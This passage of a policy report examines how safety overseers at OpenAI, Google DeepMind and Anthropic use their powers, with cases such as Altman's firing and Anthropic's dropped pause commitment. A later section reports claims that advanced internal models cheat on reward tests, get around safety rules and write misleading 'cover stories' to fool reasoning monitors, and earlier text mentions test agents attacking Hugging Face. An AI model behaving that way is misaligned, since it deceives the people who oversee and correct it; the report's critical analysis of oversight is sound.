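No release was involved, so a power to halt releases would not have helped. The SSC's right to approve safety-related actions might have covered the decision to resume, but only if someone had told the committee there was a decision to make. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone did. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation.

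Part-time directors can't reasonably be expected to follow tests from day to day, but they could set rules in advance. For example, the committee could require testing to stop after any escape from a test environment until its members have seen a report. This would let the committee act during testing instead of waiting until launch, and engineers wouldn't have to guess whether to report an odd event to the directors.

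### A right to staff that the Foundation seems not to use

A committee also needs people to read the reports it asks for. On paper, the Foundation has an unusually strong claim to resources. The commercial company must provide the staff, models and tools that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles disagreements about what is reasonable. The Foundation could presumably require the company to supply 20 researchers to work for the SSC.

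There is little sign that it has asked. When the agreements came out, Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode called himself "cautiously optimistic", particularly if Kolter's group could hire staff. Ten months later Calvin co-signed the Not For Private Gain review, which found no public evidence that any staff were dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation didn't make its first full-time hires until March 2026 and had no chief executive as of September. At the Musk trial, Taylor described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the commercial company as the part that "ensures safety".

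Borrowed researchers would also have a conflict of interest, because they would expect to return to jobs at the company they had been checking. The Foundation could avoid this by hiring its own. Twenty researchers at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, or 1% of its planned grants, and it is hard to think of a better use of the money. If the SSC really is working without staff, the reason is probably a conflict of interest rather than a lack of rights, since nine of the eleven people who could use those rights also direct the company that would have to accept the result.

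### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind has more safety councils than OpenAI, but they are much less separate from the business. It is part of Google, which Alphabet wholly owns, so the unit has no outside shareholders and no separate board on which an independent director could sit.

An internal Launch Review forum approves releases, according to Google (2026). Two councils work on safety more generally. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, analyses risks from very capable AI and makes recommendations (Google DeepMind, 2025). It works with the internal Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by Google DeepMind's chief operating officer. That council monitors emerging risks, reviews ethics and safety assessments and puts safeguards in place, according to a later account (Google DeepMind, 2025). The members of these groups are insiders with good access to information,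 but none of the three appears to include anyone from Alphabet's board.

A fourth body, the AGI Futures Council, consists of Google's senior managers and members of Alphabet's board of directors. This makes it Google's closest equivalent to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), but it compares unfavorably. Google presents the council as complementing the launch forums, which suggests that it discusses and advises while others approve launches. No agreement with a public official protects it, and Google hasn't announced any power for it to halt a release.

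Which directors take part also matters a great deal. Alphabet's directors include Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, and Sergey Brin, the Google co-founder who returned from retirement to help with AI. An engineer told Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, that Brin was "incredibly hands-on". If the council consisted of Pichai, Brin and their senior managers, it would meet the description but add no independence. Including several of Alphabet's outside directors could make it a serious check, because they could take concerns to the full board without going through the chief executive.

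Alphabet's audit and compliance committee oversees the company's major risks, which makes it the natural board committee to oversee AI risk. In 2024 some shareholders proposed adding AI explicitly to its charter. The board opposed the proposal, and it failed, which was nearly inevitable because the two founders control about half the votes. The committee's general duty to oversee risk does cover AI, but a committee that also handles accounts, privacy and legal compliance for a company of Alphabet's size won't have much time to review the test results of one model.

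### The new reporting line

On 5 August 2026, Demis Hassabis, who had led DeepMind since co-founding it, stepped down as chief executive and became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the unit's chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president. He reports to Pichai and has no separate chief executive title (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

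The chain of command is no longer than before, but a different executive now stands between the researchers and Pichai. Hassabis had a Nobel Prize, a founder's standing and a title of his own, and he could have done Google serious harm in a public dispute. 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu oversees the development of the Gemini models, frontier research and the teams behind the Gemini app. One executive is therefore responsible for both the models and a product that needs them, and a safety delay would set back both.

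Hassabis now advises Pichai on AGI strategy and Kavukcuoglu on the lab's work. His reputation could still give his advice a lot of influence, and he may have more time to think about safety than he did while running the lab. But he has less power as an adviser than he had when he made the decisions.

Three engineers told Nolan that the change moved power towards Google's headquarters in California and that the lab was losing some of its independence. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. The engineers spoke anonymously, after Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed several deadlines and well-known colleagues had left, so some of their pessimism may have had little to do with governance. The missed deadlines still matter for safety, because a new leader whose first task is to catch up with rivals will find it harder to allow three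 more weeks of testing.

### The ethics board and the bid for independence

Before DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in January 2014, they asked for an ethics board to oversee the use of its technology, and Google agreed. They also got a promise that the military wouldn't use their work. Google never publicly named the board's members, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the board met or ever disagreed with anyone.

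DeepMind's founders then spent years trying to get something stronger. They argued that a single corporation shouldn't control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build, and considered a legal structure like those nonprofits use. One proposal would have given DeepMind its own board of Alphabet representatives and independent members, so that Alphabet could influence decisions but not control them.

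The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had called off the talks. Hassabis told staff that a review board made up mostly of senior Google executives would examine DeepMind's work instead. The AGI Futures Council, which includes senior managers and Alphabet directors, looks much like a successor to that board.

Google's refusal is understandable. It had paid hundreds of millions of dollars for DeepMind and covered years of losses, and few parent companies would give up control of a unit just as its research was becoming valuable. The founders' best chance to secure an independent board was before the sale, when they could still have refused to sell. Afterwards they needed Google's consent, and their only leverage was the threat to resign.

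The promise about military use shows that a company can drop a commitment when no independent body protects it. In February 2025 Google removed from its public AI principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In April 2026 it signed a deal that lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. There may be good arguments for both decisions, but Google would have had to present them to an ethics board if one had held a veto.

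### Parent-company directors at other developers

Councils like these seem to be rare. SpaceX acquired xAI in 2026, as TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* mentions, but no safety council with SpaceX directors is publicly documented at xAI. Such a council might not help much, because Musk leads both companies and a SpaceX director who objected to an xAI launch would be challenging the head of both.

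The leading Chinese developers also have no documented council of this kind. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund with the same founder, and Alibaba builds its Qwen models inside the group. These companies publish little about how they make safety decisions, so the lack of documentation is only weak evidence that no such council exists.

Naver Cloud, a subsidiary of South Korea's Naver, develops the group's AI models. Under the group's 2024 safety framework, a working group decides which AI risks to raise with Naver's board or its risk management committee, which then makes the final decision. This gives the parent's directors a formal role, although the working group controls what reaches them. Microsoft, which was an investor in OpenAI and its partner but not its parent, once had influence over it through a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed releases.

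### A charity or ordinary shareholders

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that their different legal structures make little difference, because all three resolve conflicts in favour of financial interest. AI development costs so much that every developer, even one with a charitable parent, needs investors or large profits. OpenAI, for example, restructured largely to raise money more easily.

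The conclusion is probably too strong. The SSC's two formal delays are small counterexamples, unless OpenAI lost almost nothing by delaying. The critics behind Not For Private Gain think the restructuring was a loss for the public, but their *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) still describes the final version as a substantial improvement on the first proposal. They had something left to monitor mainly because the charity kept control.

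Alphabet earns most of its money from businesses other than AI models, so it could survive a long delay to a model much more easily than OpenAI could. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that leading on models is "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google could do well without it. The law would also allow a delay, because directors of an ordinary corporation like Alphabet have wide discretion to decide that a rushed launch would hurt the company in the long run. Alphabet may therefore be the parent best able to be cautious, even though it has promised the least.

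But having the money to delay a launch doesn't give anyone at Alphabet a reason to do so. When Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 to start a public benefit corporation, he told the New York Times that being outside a public company leaves room for decisions that aren't purely in the company's financial interest. If Alphabet's directors launch a model that their own safety staff consider too dangerous, corporate law requires them to justify the decision only to shareholders, most of whom would like the revenue.

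A charitable parent is subject to outside enforcement. California's attorney general can take OpenAI to court over the agreement and has opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident. This enforcement arguably matters more than the charitable purpose itself, because nine people with divided loyalties can interpret a purpose loosely but can't dismiss the attorney general. Alphabet, by contrast, could dissolve the AGI Futures Council without anyone's permission.

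## What happened when safety staff and management disagreed at AI companies

Disputes are the best available test of whether overseers can use their formal powers. Most disputes at AI companies stay private, but one lawsuit exposed several at OpenAI. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued it in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose, and in spring 2026 a court in Oakland, California, heard three weeks of testimony. Fortune (2026) reports that the jury took two hours to reject Musk's claims because he had filed them too late. The jury didn't rule on the merits, so no court has decided which witnesses were right about safety.

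Several witnesses had a stake in the case. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, its former chief scientist, now run rival AI companies. But Sutskever testified that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and that it was probably paying his legal fees, which makes his criticisms of the company more believable.

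### OpenAI's board fires Sam Altman

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit could dismiss the chief executive, and no investor could dismiss the directors. Tasha McCauley, a director since 2018, had thought this structure would resist pressure from investors, according to Piedmont Exedra. The structure also depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed, which they had not always done. Zilis testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the company releasing ChatGPT without communicating with the directors.

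Sutskever, who was both a director and chief scientist, had considered removing Altman for at least a year. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he says he was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors left during 2023, leaving Altman, company president Greg Brockman, Sutskever, and the independent directors McCauley, Helen Toner and Adam D'Angelo. Sutskever and the independent directors now had four of the six votes.

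The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo in a disappearing email. The memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions disappear. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever didn't check her claims with the other people involved. When a lawyer asked why, he said it hadn't occurred to him.

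The directors' secrecy was understandable, but it hindered them because they could hardly question other executives, line up a lasting replacement or prepare the staff without alerting Altman. When they fired him on 17 November, even Murati, their main source, didn't back them. She testified that Altman had created chaos and had sometimes deceived her, but Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she wanted him to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She thought the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart."

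Employees then signed a letter demanding that the directors resign, and threatened to leave for a new Microsoft subsidiary if they didn't. Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI that year. Microsoft had no vote on the board, but the subsidiary gave staff somewhere to go, which made their threat credible. The directors could legally have kept Altman out, but the company might have been left with hardly any researchers.

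OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that it would be consistent. Her answer has some logic, because anyone who can threaten the company can defeat an overseer who will never accept damage to it. But destroying OpenAI might not have made anyone safer, because most of the researchers would probably have continued their work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority.

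The board also discussed a merger that weekend in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever opposed it, and practical obstacles quickly ended the talks. He now thinks the board rushed the firing because its members were inexperienced. He hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way, a serious misjudgement given that he was the only director in the group who worked with them every day.

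Altman won within four days. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats, and only D'Angelo remained. Altman also had a say in who replaced them, texting Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to suggest a board of D'Angelo, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, with Taylor handling the investigation that the departing directors had demanded. *‘Strong, strong no’* (2026) describes another thread, in which Altman and three Microsoft executives discussed possible directors. The title quotes the objection of Microsoft's chief technology officer to Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business.

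People still disagree about whether OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman over safety. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) mentions safety concerns as the rationale offered for the firing. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the firing and attributed it to a breakdown in trust instead. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, who hired the firm, but that he was too far removed to judge the investigation itself.

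The review's finding is probably right, but a breakdown in trust is also a safety problem when a board depends on the chief executive for information. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". One example in Sutskever's memo concerned a safety review.

### The joint Microsoft–OpenAI safety board

Microsoft and OpenAI set up the processes for their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and that a model reaching one would trigger a review before its first release or wider deployment. Staff prepared detailed records of how they had measured and reduced the risks. By then the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4, and Microsoft ran a separate review of its own products afterwards.

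Microsoft called this a review process and didn't describe it as a veto. Toner thought the safety board's work was fairly rough, though she said in her deposition that its methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time (Lopatto, 2026).

The best-documented attempt to skip a review involved a GPT model in 2023. According to Futurism, Murati testified that Altman falsely told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared the model to bypass the safety board. Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel. She then made sure the model went through the board, according to Tokenfeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety*.

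If that is what happened, the safety process prevailed because the chief technology officer was senior enough to call the company's top lawyer easily and check what Altman had told her. An engineer three levels down would probably have taken his word for it.

Musk's lawyer argued instead that Altman had released the model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review. The sworn evidence for this is thin. Sutskever's memo included a section on the episode, but when a lawyer for OpenAI questioned him, he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the board or whether Altman had opposed a review. He had believed Murati's account, and conceded that secondhand knowledge should lead to further investigation. Murati described her criticism of Altman as entirely about management.

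McCauley testified that Altman's false statement about the lawyers concerned the launch of GPT-4 Turbo in India. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation, reports that Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required review, and that Altman hadn't disclosed the release. These may be separate events, or one account may name the wrong model. If the second account is accurate, Microsoft bypassed a safety board it helped to run, and Altman didn't tell the nonprofit's directors.

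David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk's side about how nonprofit boards should behave. He argued that if Altman had skipped the review and misled people about it, the board couldn't have tolerated this even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side paid him to testify, but his argument seems right, because a review board can only examine the models it is sent, so an executive who can declare a model exempt has more power than the reviewers. The obvious remedy is to give the reviewers a list of every planned release and let them decide which to examine.

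### A promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to find ways to control AI much smarter than people. Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike, led it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. The promise was unusually generous, but the team didn't control the chips. Managers set budgets each quarter, and anyone who needed more had to ask.

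Fortune (2024) reports that higher-ups routinely rejected the team's requests for extra capacity when it made them between quarterly budget meetings. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Murati was among those involved in the decisions. Neither responded to Fortune's questions. The team still published some research, including experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one.

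Management won this dispute. Leike complained to the board that OpenAI was putting product and revenue first. He and Sutskever left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up their team less than a year after announcing it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on another safety team, AGI Readiness, testified that OpenAI dissolved it too at the end of 2024. Its members could look for other jobs in the company, but she found none that would let her continue the work she wanted to do.

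How badly OpenAI broke its promise is harder to establish. The summary of the New Yorker investigation puts the team's share at between 1% and 2%, often on the oldest hardware. That looks like a tenth or less of what OpenAI promised, but the promise was for a share of the computing power secured by July 2023, and the company was buying more all the time. Suppose it had doubled its capacity by the following May:

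| Reading of the promise | Team's share of total capacity in May 2024 |
|---|---|
| A fifth of the July 2023 capacity, available throughout | 10% |
| The same amount of computing, spread evenly over four years | 2.5% |
| Reported share | 1% to 2% |

On the second reading, the team got somewhat less than promised, though not scandalously less. OpenAI could have planned to catch up in later years, but it closed the team before trying to. The figures in the table are only illustrative, but they show how a company can make a promise about resources that outsiders cannot check. A usable promise would state an amount for each quarter and name someone, preferably a director, who had to approve any shortfall.

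OpenAI's defenders can point out that its customers needed the same chips. Several witnesses at the trial, including the company's "chief futurist", rejected the claim that OpenAI had abandoned its safety commitments for profit (Miller, 2026, *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting*). Campbell herself accepted under cross-examination that commercial products needed a lot of computing power, though she didn't think the products were necessarily needed for the mission.

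Murati reportedly insisted on a safety review, but she also helped to refuse computing power to a safety team. She may have had good reasons both times. But a review takes a few days of other people's work, whereas giving up a fifth of the chips would have left fewer for the products and research she was responsible for. So a manager who sincerely supports safety work can still be the wrong person to decide how much of it to fund.

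### Google moves its responsibility team

Google's dispute is about where in the company its AI responsibility team belongs. The team had roughly 90 people and was part of Google DeepMind, close to the researchers who built the models. It helped identify risks and cybersecurity threats in new models but had no publicly known power to stop a release.

In late August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* reported that Google was moving its AI safety team into its global affairs organisation as part of a wider reorganisation in early September. The move would bring the team closer to the people who handle Google's lobbying and public policy. Some staff worried that the team would lose independence and find it harder to spot dangers. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also mentions fears about the team's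 access. There is no sign that these objections changed the plan.

A move like this has reasonable arguments behind it, whatever Google's own reasons were. Inside DeepMind, the team ultimately answered to the executive responsible for both the Gemini models and the Gemini app. Banks put their risk function outside the business it checks, and moving the team out of DeepMind does the same. The move could also help Google apply one set of standards to all its products.

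But moving the responsibility team from the product side to global affairs, the lobbying side, gives it a different and possibly worse conflict of interest. If the team finds that a model is dangerous, its new colleagues may have to explain the finding to the governments they are trying to persuade. They might prefer a less alarming version, or nothing in writing.

Distance also makes it harder to hear about problems early. The illustrative insider from earlier saw 80% of dangerous decisions and spoke up about half of them. If the move meant the team saw only 50%, it would have to speak up about 80% of those to report as many problems as before, which is a big increase to expect from a new reporting line. Google could greatly improve the trade-off by guaranteeing the team's access to unreleased models and letting it report to Alphabet's directors without going through global affairs.

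### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Unlike in the other cases, there is no public evidence that Anthropic's overseers disagreed with management. But the company gave up a rule that an overseer could have used in a dispute.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to pause if its models reached a new capability level before it had adequate safeguards for that level. GovAI points out that the policy always had an exception. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

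The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and the chief executive could propose dropping the commitment, and the board could approve the change. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could object but not block it. The Trust's directors did not become a majority of the board until seven weeks later. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who is married to the company's president, led the rewrite.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce agreement about the danger, but the tests were too ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

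Anthropic also argued that it couldn't meet the highest standards alone. A RAND Corporation report describes security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need government help. Anthropic thought that if it paused while less careful companies continued, it would lose its ability to do safety research and the world would be no safer.

A further argument is that a strict rule could have produced less honest reports. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a threshold could force the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop. This gave everyone who judged the tests a reason to decide that the model fell just short. In Tirole's terms, the pause commitment made silence more valuable.

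GovAI's researchers reacted badly at first when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, but later viewed the change more positively, mainly because of the new Risk Reports and because they preferred honesty to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal and perhaps brought in regulators, while a Risk Report that admits the danger and justifies going ahead won't have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitment without the reports.

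Under Anthropic's old policy, if a model could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Under version 3.0, the automated-research threshold only commits Anthropic to pursue goals from its safety roadmap, which it describes as public goals and not hard commitments. Less than nine months after the change, Anthropic announced that it had met the new threshold. The old thresholds applied to individual models, so it isn't certain that they would have required anything by then, but the question would have been seriously disputed.

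Anthropic was probably right that it wouldn't have kept the old commitment in every case. But a Responsible Scaling Officer who wanted to stop a model could once point to a written rule and ask the chief executive to explain publicly why the company was breaking it. Now the officer has to win an argument about whether the benefits justify the risks, against people who know the business case better. Anthropic could easily have kept some of the officer's leverage. GovAI suggests requiring the board's approval for any model above a certain capability level, or committing to a minimum number of staff working on safety goals.

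### Employees who doubt their own companies' models

The most recent dispute was still unresolved in early December 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. The sources said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release these more powerful models safely.

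Their worries are partly technical. Companies train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating to get the reward, including by getting around safety rules. Researchers have also relied on monitors that check a model's written reasoning for bad plans, but sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the monitors. If so, the tests that an oversight body relies on may be getting less informative as the decisions get more important.

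Most employees have no formal power over a release. They can argue with their managers, use a whistleblowing channel, leave or talk to a journalist. Some staff want their companies to keep future models internal, and others want them to stop training new ones. Several told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

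The companies didn't reject the concerns. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own detriment. It also said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work.

Anthropic's point about internal models is a good one, though it is convenient for a company that sells models. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were unreleased models that OpenAI was testing. Keeping a dangerous model inside the company protects the public from people who would misuse it, but not from a model that its developers can't contain. This is a problem for oversight bodies whose main power is over releases. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a launch, but if the company never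 launches the model, the committee may have no obvious moment to step in.

Nobody has clearly won yet. The models in question are still unreleased, which might mean that management is listening to safety staff, that the models aren't finished, or that the companies can earn enough from them without releasing them. It is also unclear how widespread the doubts are. Two dozen people are a small fraction of the staff at two large companies, some of the sources work elsewhere, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But the doubts don't seem to be fringe. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment research wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

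### Delays and changes that overseers have won

Safety processes sometimes change what a company does. The clearest case is the SSC's two formal requests for OpenAI to delay a model, which the committee's chair, Kolter, described under oath. The requests may not have been about catastrophic risks, since Kolter had earlier told O'Brien that the committee also considers matters such as chatbots' effects on people's mental health. A delay over mental health would still be a success, but it wouldn't be much evidence of how the committee would handle a model that could help to build a weapon.

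Murati's referral of a model to the Deployment Safety Board is a second probable case. Anthropic's training delay is a third, although the company hasn't said who asked for it. If managers decided on the delay, it is evidence of caution rather than of independent oversight.

A written policy can also change a product without a dispute. In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't rule out that its new model Claude Opus 4 had passed a threshold for biological and chemical weapons, so it activated the stricter safeguards that its scaling policy prescribed. These included filters on users' questions and the model's answers. Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to develop them. That is the company's own account, but it is plausible, because engineers could see from the policy well in advance what they would need before a launch.

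As far as outsiders can tell, none of these successes cost the business much. The overseers asked for more data, a required review or safeguards that the company had already planned for. They lost when they tried to take something big from management, such as the chief executive's job or a fifth of the chips. Six cases are far too few to prove a pattern, but they fit the earlier prediction that overseers do best where the least money is at stake.

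### Why the public record misleads

An overseer's successes are usually less visible than its failures. If a committee persuades management to delay a launch by three weeks, the launch looks like any other to the public. The company doesn't want to advertise that its model had a problem, and the committee wants managers to keep confiding in it, so both have a reason to say nothing. But when the overseer loses, someone may resign in protest, leak documents or sue.

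The proceedings of Kolter's committee are confidential. The public learned of its two delays only because Kolter testified in a lawsuit that Musk had brought against OpenAI over something else. Without that lawsuit, an outsider could reasonably have believed that the committee had never delayed anything.

But some failures are even quieter than the successes. If a worried employee decides not to object, there is no dispute to leak. The following numbers are made up, but they illustrate how far apart the record and the truth could be:

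| What happened | Number of cases | Chance of becoming public | Public cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer objected and won | 60 | 5% | 3 |
| Overseer objected and lost | 40 | 30% | 12 |
| Somebody saw a danger but kept quiet | 100 | 0% | 0 |

A newspaper reader would see 15 disputes, of which the overseers won 3, and conclude that they succeed 20% of the time. A director who knew about every dispute would put the figure at 60%, so the reader would underestimate how often overseers succeed when they object. The most important figure is the share of all dangerous decisions that overseers stopped, which was only 60 of 200, or 30%. A director who relied on the 60% figure would therefore overestimate how well the company prevents dangerous decisions.

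Deterrence makes the record even harder to interpret, because a risky launch that managers never propose leaves no trace. The record can also overstate the influence of safety staff, because companies can publicise delays that make them look responsible. Anthropic volunteered its training delay in response to a damaging story, and it would have been much less likely to volunteer that its managers had refused a request for one.

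The record is also fuller for OpenAI than for Anthropic or Alphabet. OpenAI looks worst in these cases partly because its former directors and executives had to testify under oath, and lawyers could demand their text messages. Nobody has questioned Anthropic's trustees or Alphabet's directors in the same way. Those two companies may have had fewer disputes, or the disputes may still be secret, so this evidence is not a sound basis for ranking the three.

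Oversight bodies could correct some of this. The SSC could publish, a year later, how many releases it had delayed, for how long, and how often management had resisted. It wouldn't need to name the models, and rivals would learn almost nothing useful. The figures wouldn't include concerns that employees never raised, so the committee would also need to survey staff anonymously about how often they had stayed silent.

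## Experiments and statistics on auditors, bank risk officers and outside directors

The disputes at AI companies are too few and too varied to show how much an overseer's independence matters. Auditors, bank risk officers and outside directors provide much larger samples. But companies usually choose their own overseers, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. An experiment in India avoided this problem by assigning overseers at random.

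### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses the auditor and pays the fee. The court that created the system added safeguards, including a ban on auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and a power for the regulator to strike off firms that file false reports.

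*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the safeguards hadn't worked. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably making up their readings.

The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 plants in two industrial regions that needed this kind of audit. About half kept the old system for two years. For the other half, four things changed:

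1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but 59% did in the repeat readings. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. A reading in that range clears the plant and probably attracts less attention than a suspiciously low one.

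Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Among audit firms that worked under both systems at once, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a plant complied when the plant hadn't hired it. The improvement therefore came from firms changing their behaviour when their incentives changed, not from more honest firms joining the new system.

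The plants' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings typically vary). Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because honest reports changed what a plant did only if the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

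The estimate for pollution is less certain than the one for false reports, because a few extremely dirty plants strongly influence it. Capping the highest 1% of readings shrinks the estimated fall to 0.11 standard deviations, though the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were real.

### Why the experiment can't isolate payment

Paying auditors from a central fund is the easiest part to copy, but the experiment can't show whether it is enough by itself. Every plant in the new system got the whole package, and the sample was too small to test each part separately.

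The parts also probably depend on each other. If a fund pays but the plant still chooses the auditor, the plant can look for a lenient one. If nobody repeats the readings, the auditor can keep the higher fee and skip the sampling, or take a bribe from the plant.

Duflo and colleagues found that reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began, while it stayed flat at the other plants. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't assign it at random, and a new allocation of auditors began at the same time.

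An AI company that stopped paying its evaluators but still chose them would copy only part of what worked in Gujarat. A closer copy would need an outside body to assign evaluators to companies, a common fund to pay them, and a second team to repeat some of their tests. Assignments might have to last several years, because evaluators need time to learn how a company trains its models, just as financial auditors, according to Duflo and colleagues, need time to learn a client's books.

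The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, though these figures rest on strong assumptions. They warn that the effects might weaken after two years, for example if the people repeating the readings began to collude with the auditors.

### Taking a side changes private judgment

Many of the auditors in Gujarat must have known that their numbers were false. An overseer at an AI company may be more likely to make an honest mistake in the company's favour. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls this "moral seduction", in which professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

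*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested the idea in three experiments. In the first, 139 professional auditors from a large accounting firm read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. The difference is modest, but nobody's job or pay depended on the answer. The auditors also had reason to be careful, because they had recently left Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after a criminal conviction, and the consent form told them that the research was about bias.

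In the second experiment, 112 members of the public played buyers and sellers of a company, or agents advising them. After advising their clients, the agents estimated the company's value in a report that only the experimenters would see. They earned extra money if their estimate was close to an expert panel's, which was $14 million. The sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Both groups had read the same information and wanted to be accurate, but they couldn't set aside their clients' point of view.

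The agents knew that they might be biased but greatly underestimated how much. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but those estimates were about $4 million below the experts'. In the third experiment, 57% of agents bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the experts', but only 25% of agents were that close.

The researchers also varied how the agents were paid. Some received a flat fee, some a share of their client's gains, and some could hope for future business from the client. The type of pay made no significant difference to the private estimates. But there were only 56 agents, divided among six combinations of role and pay, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The experiment is much better evidence that taking a side can bias people without a financial incentive than that such incentives don't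 matter.

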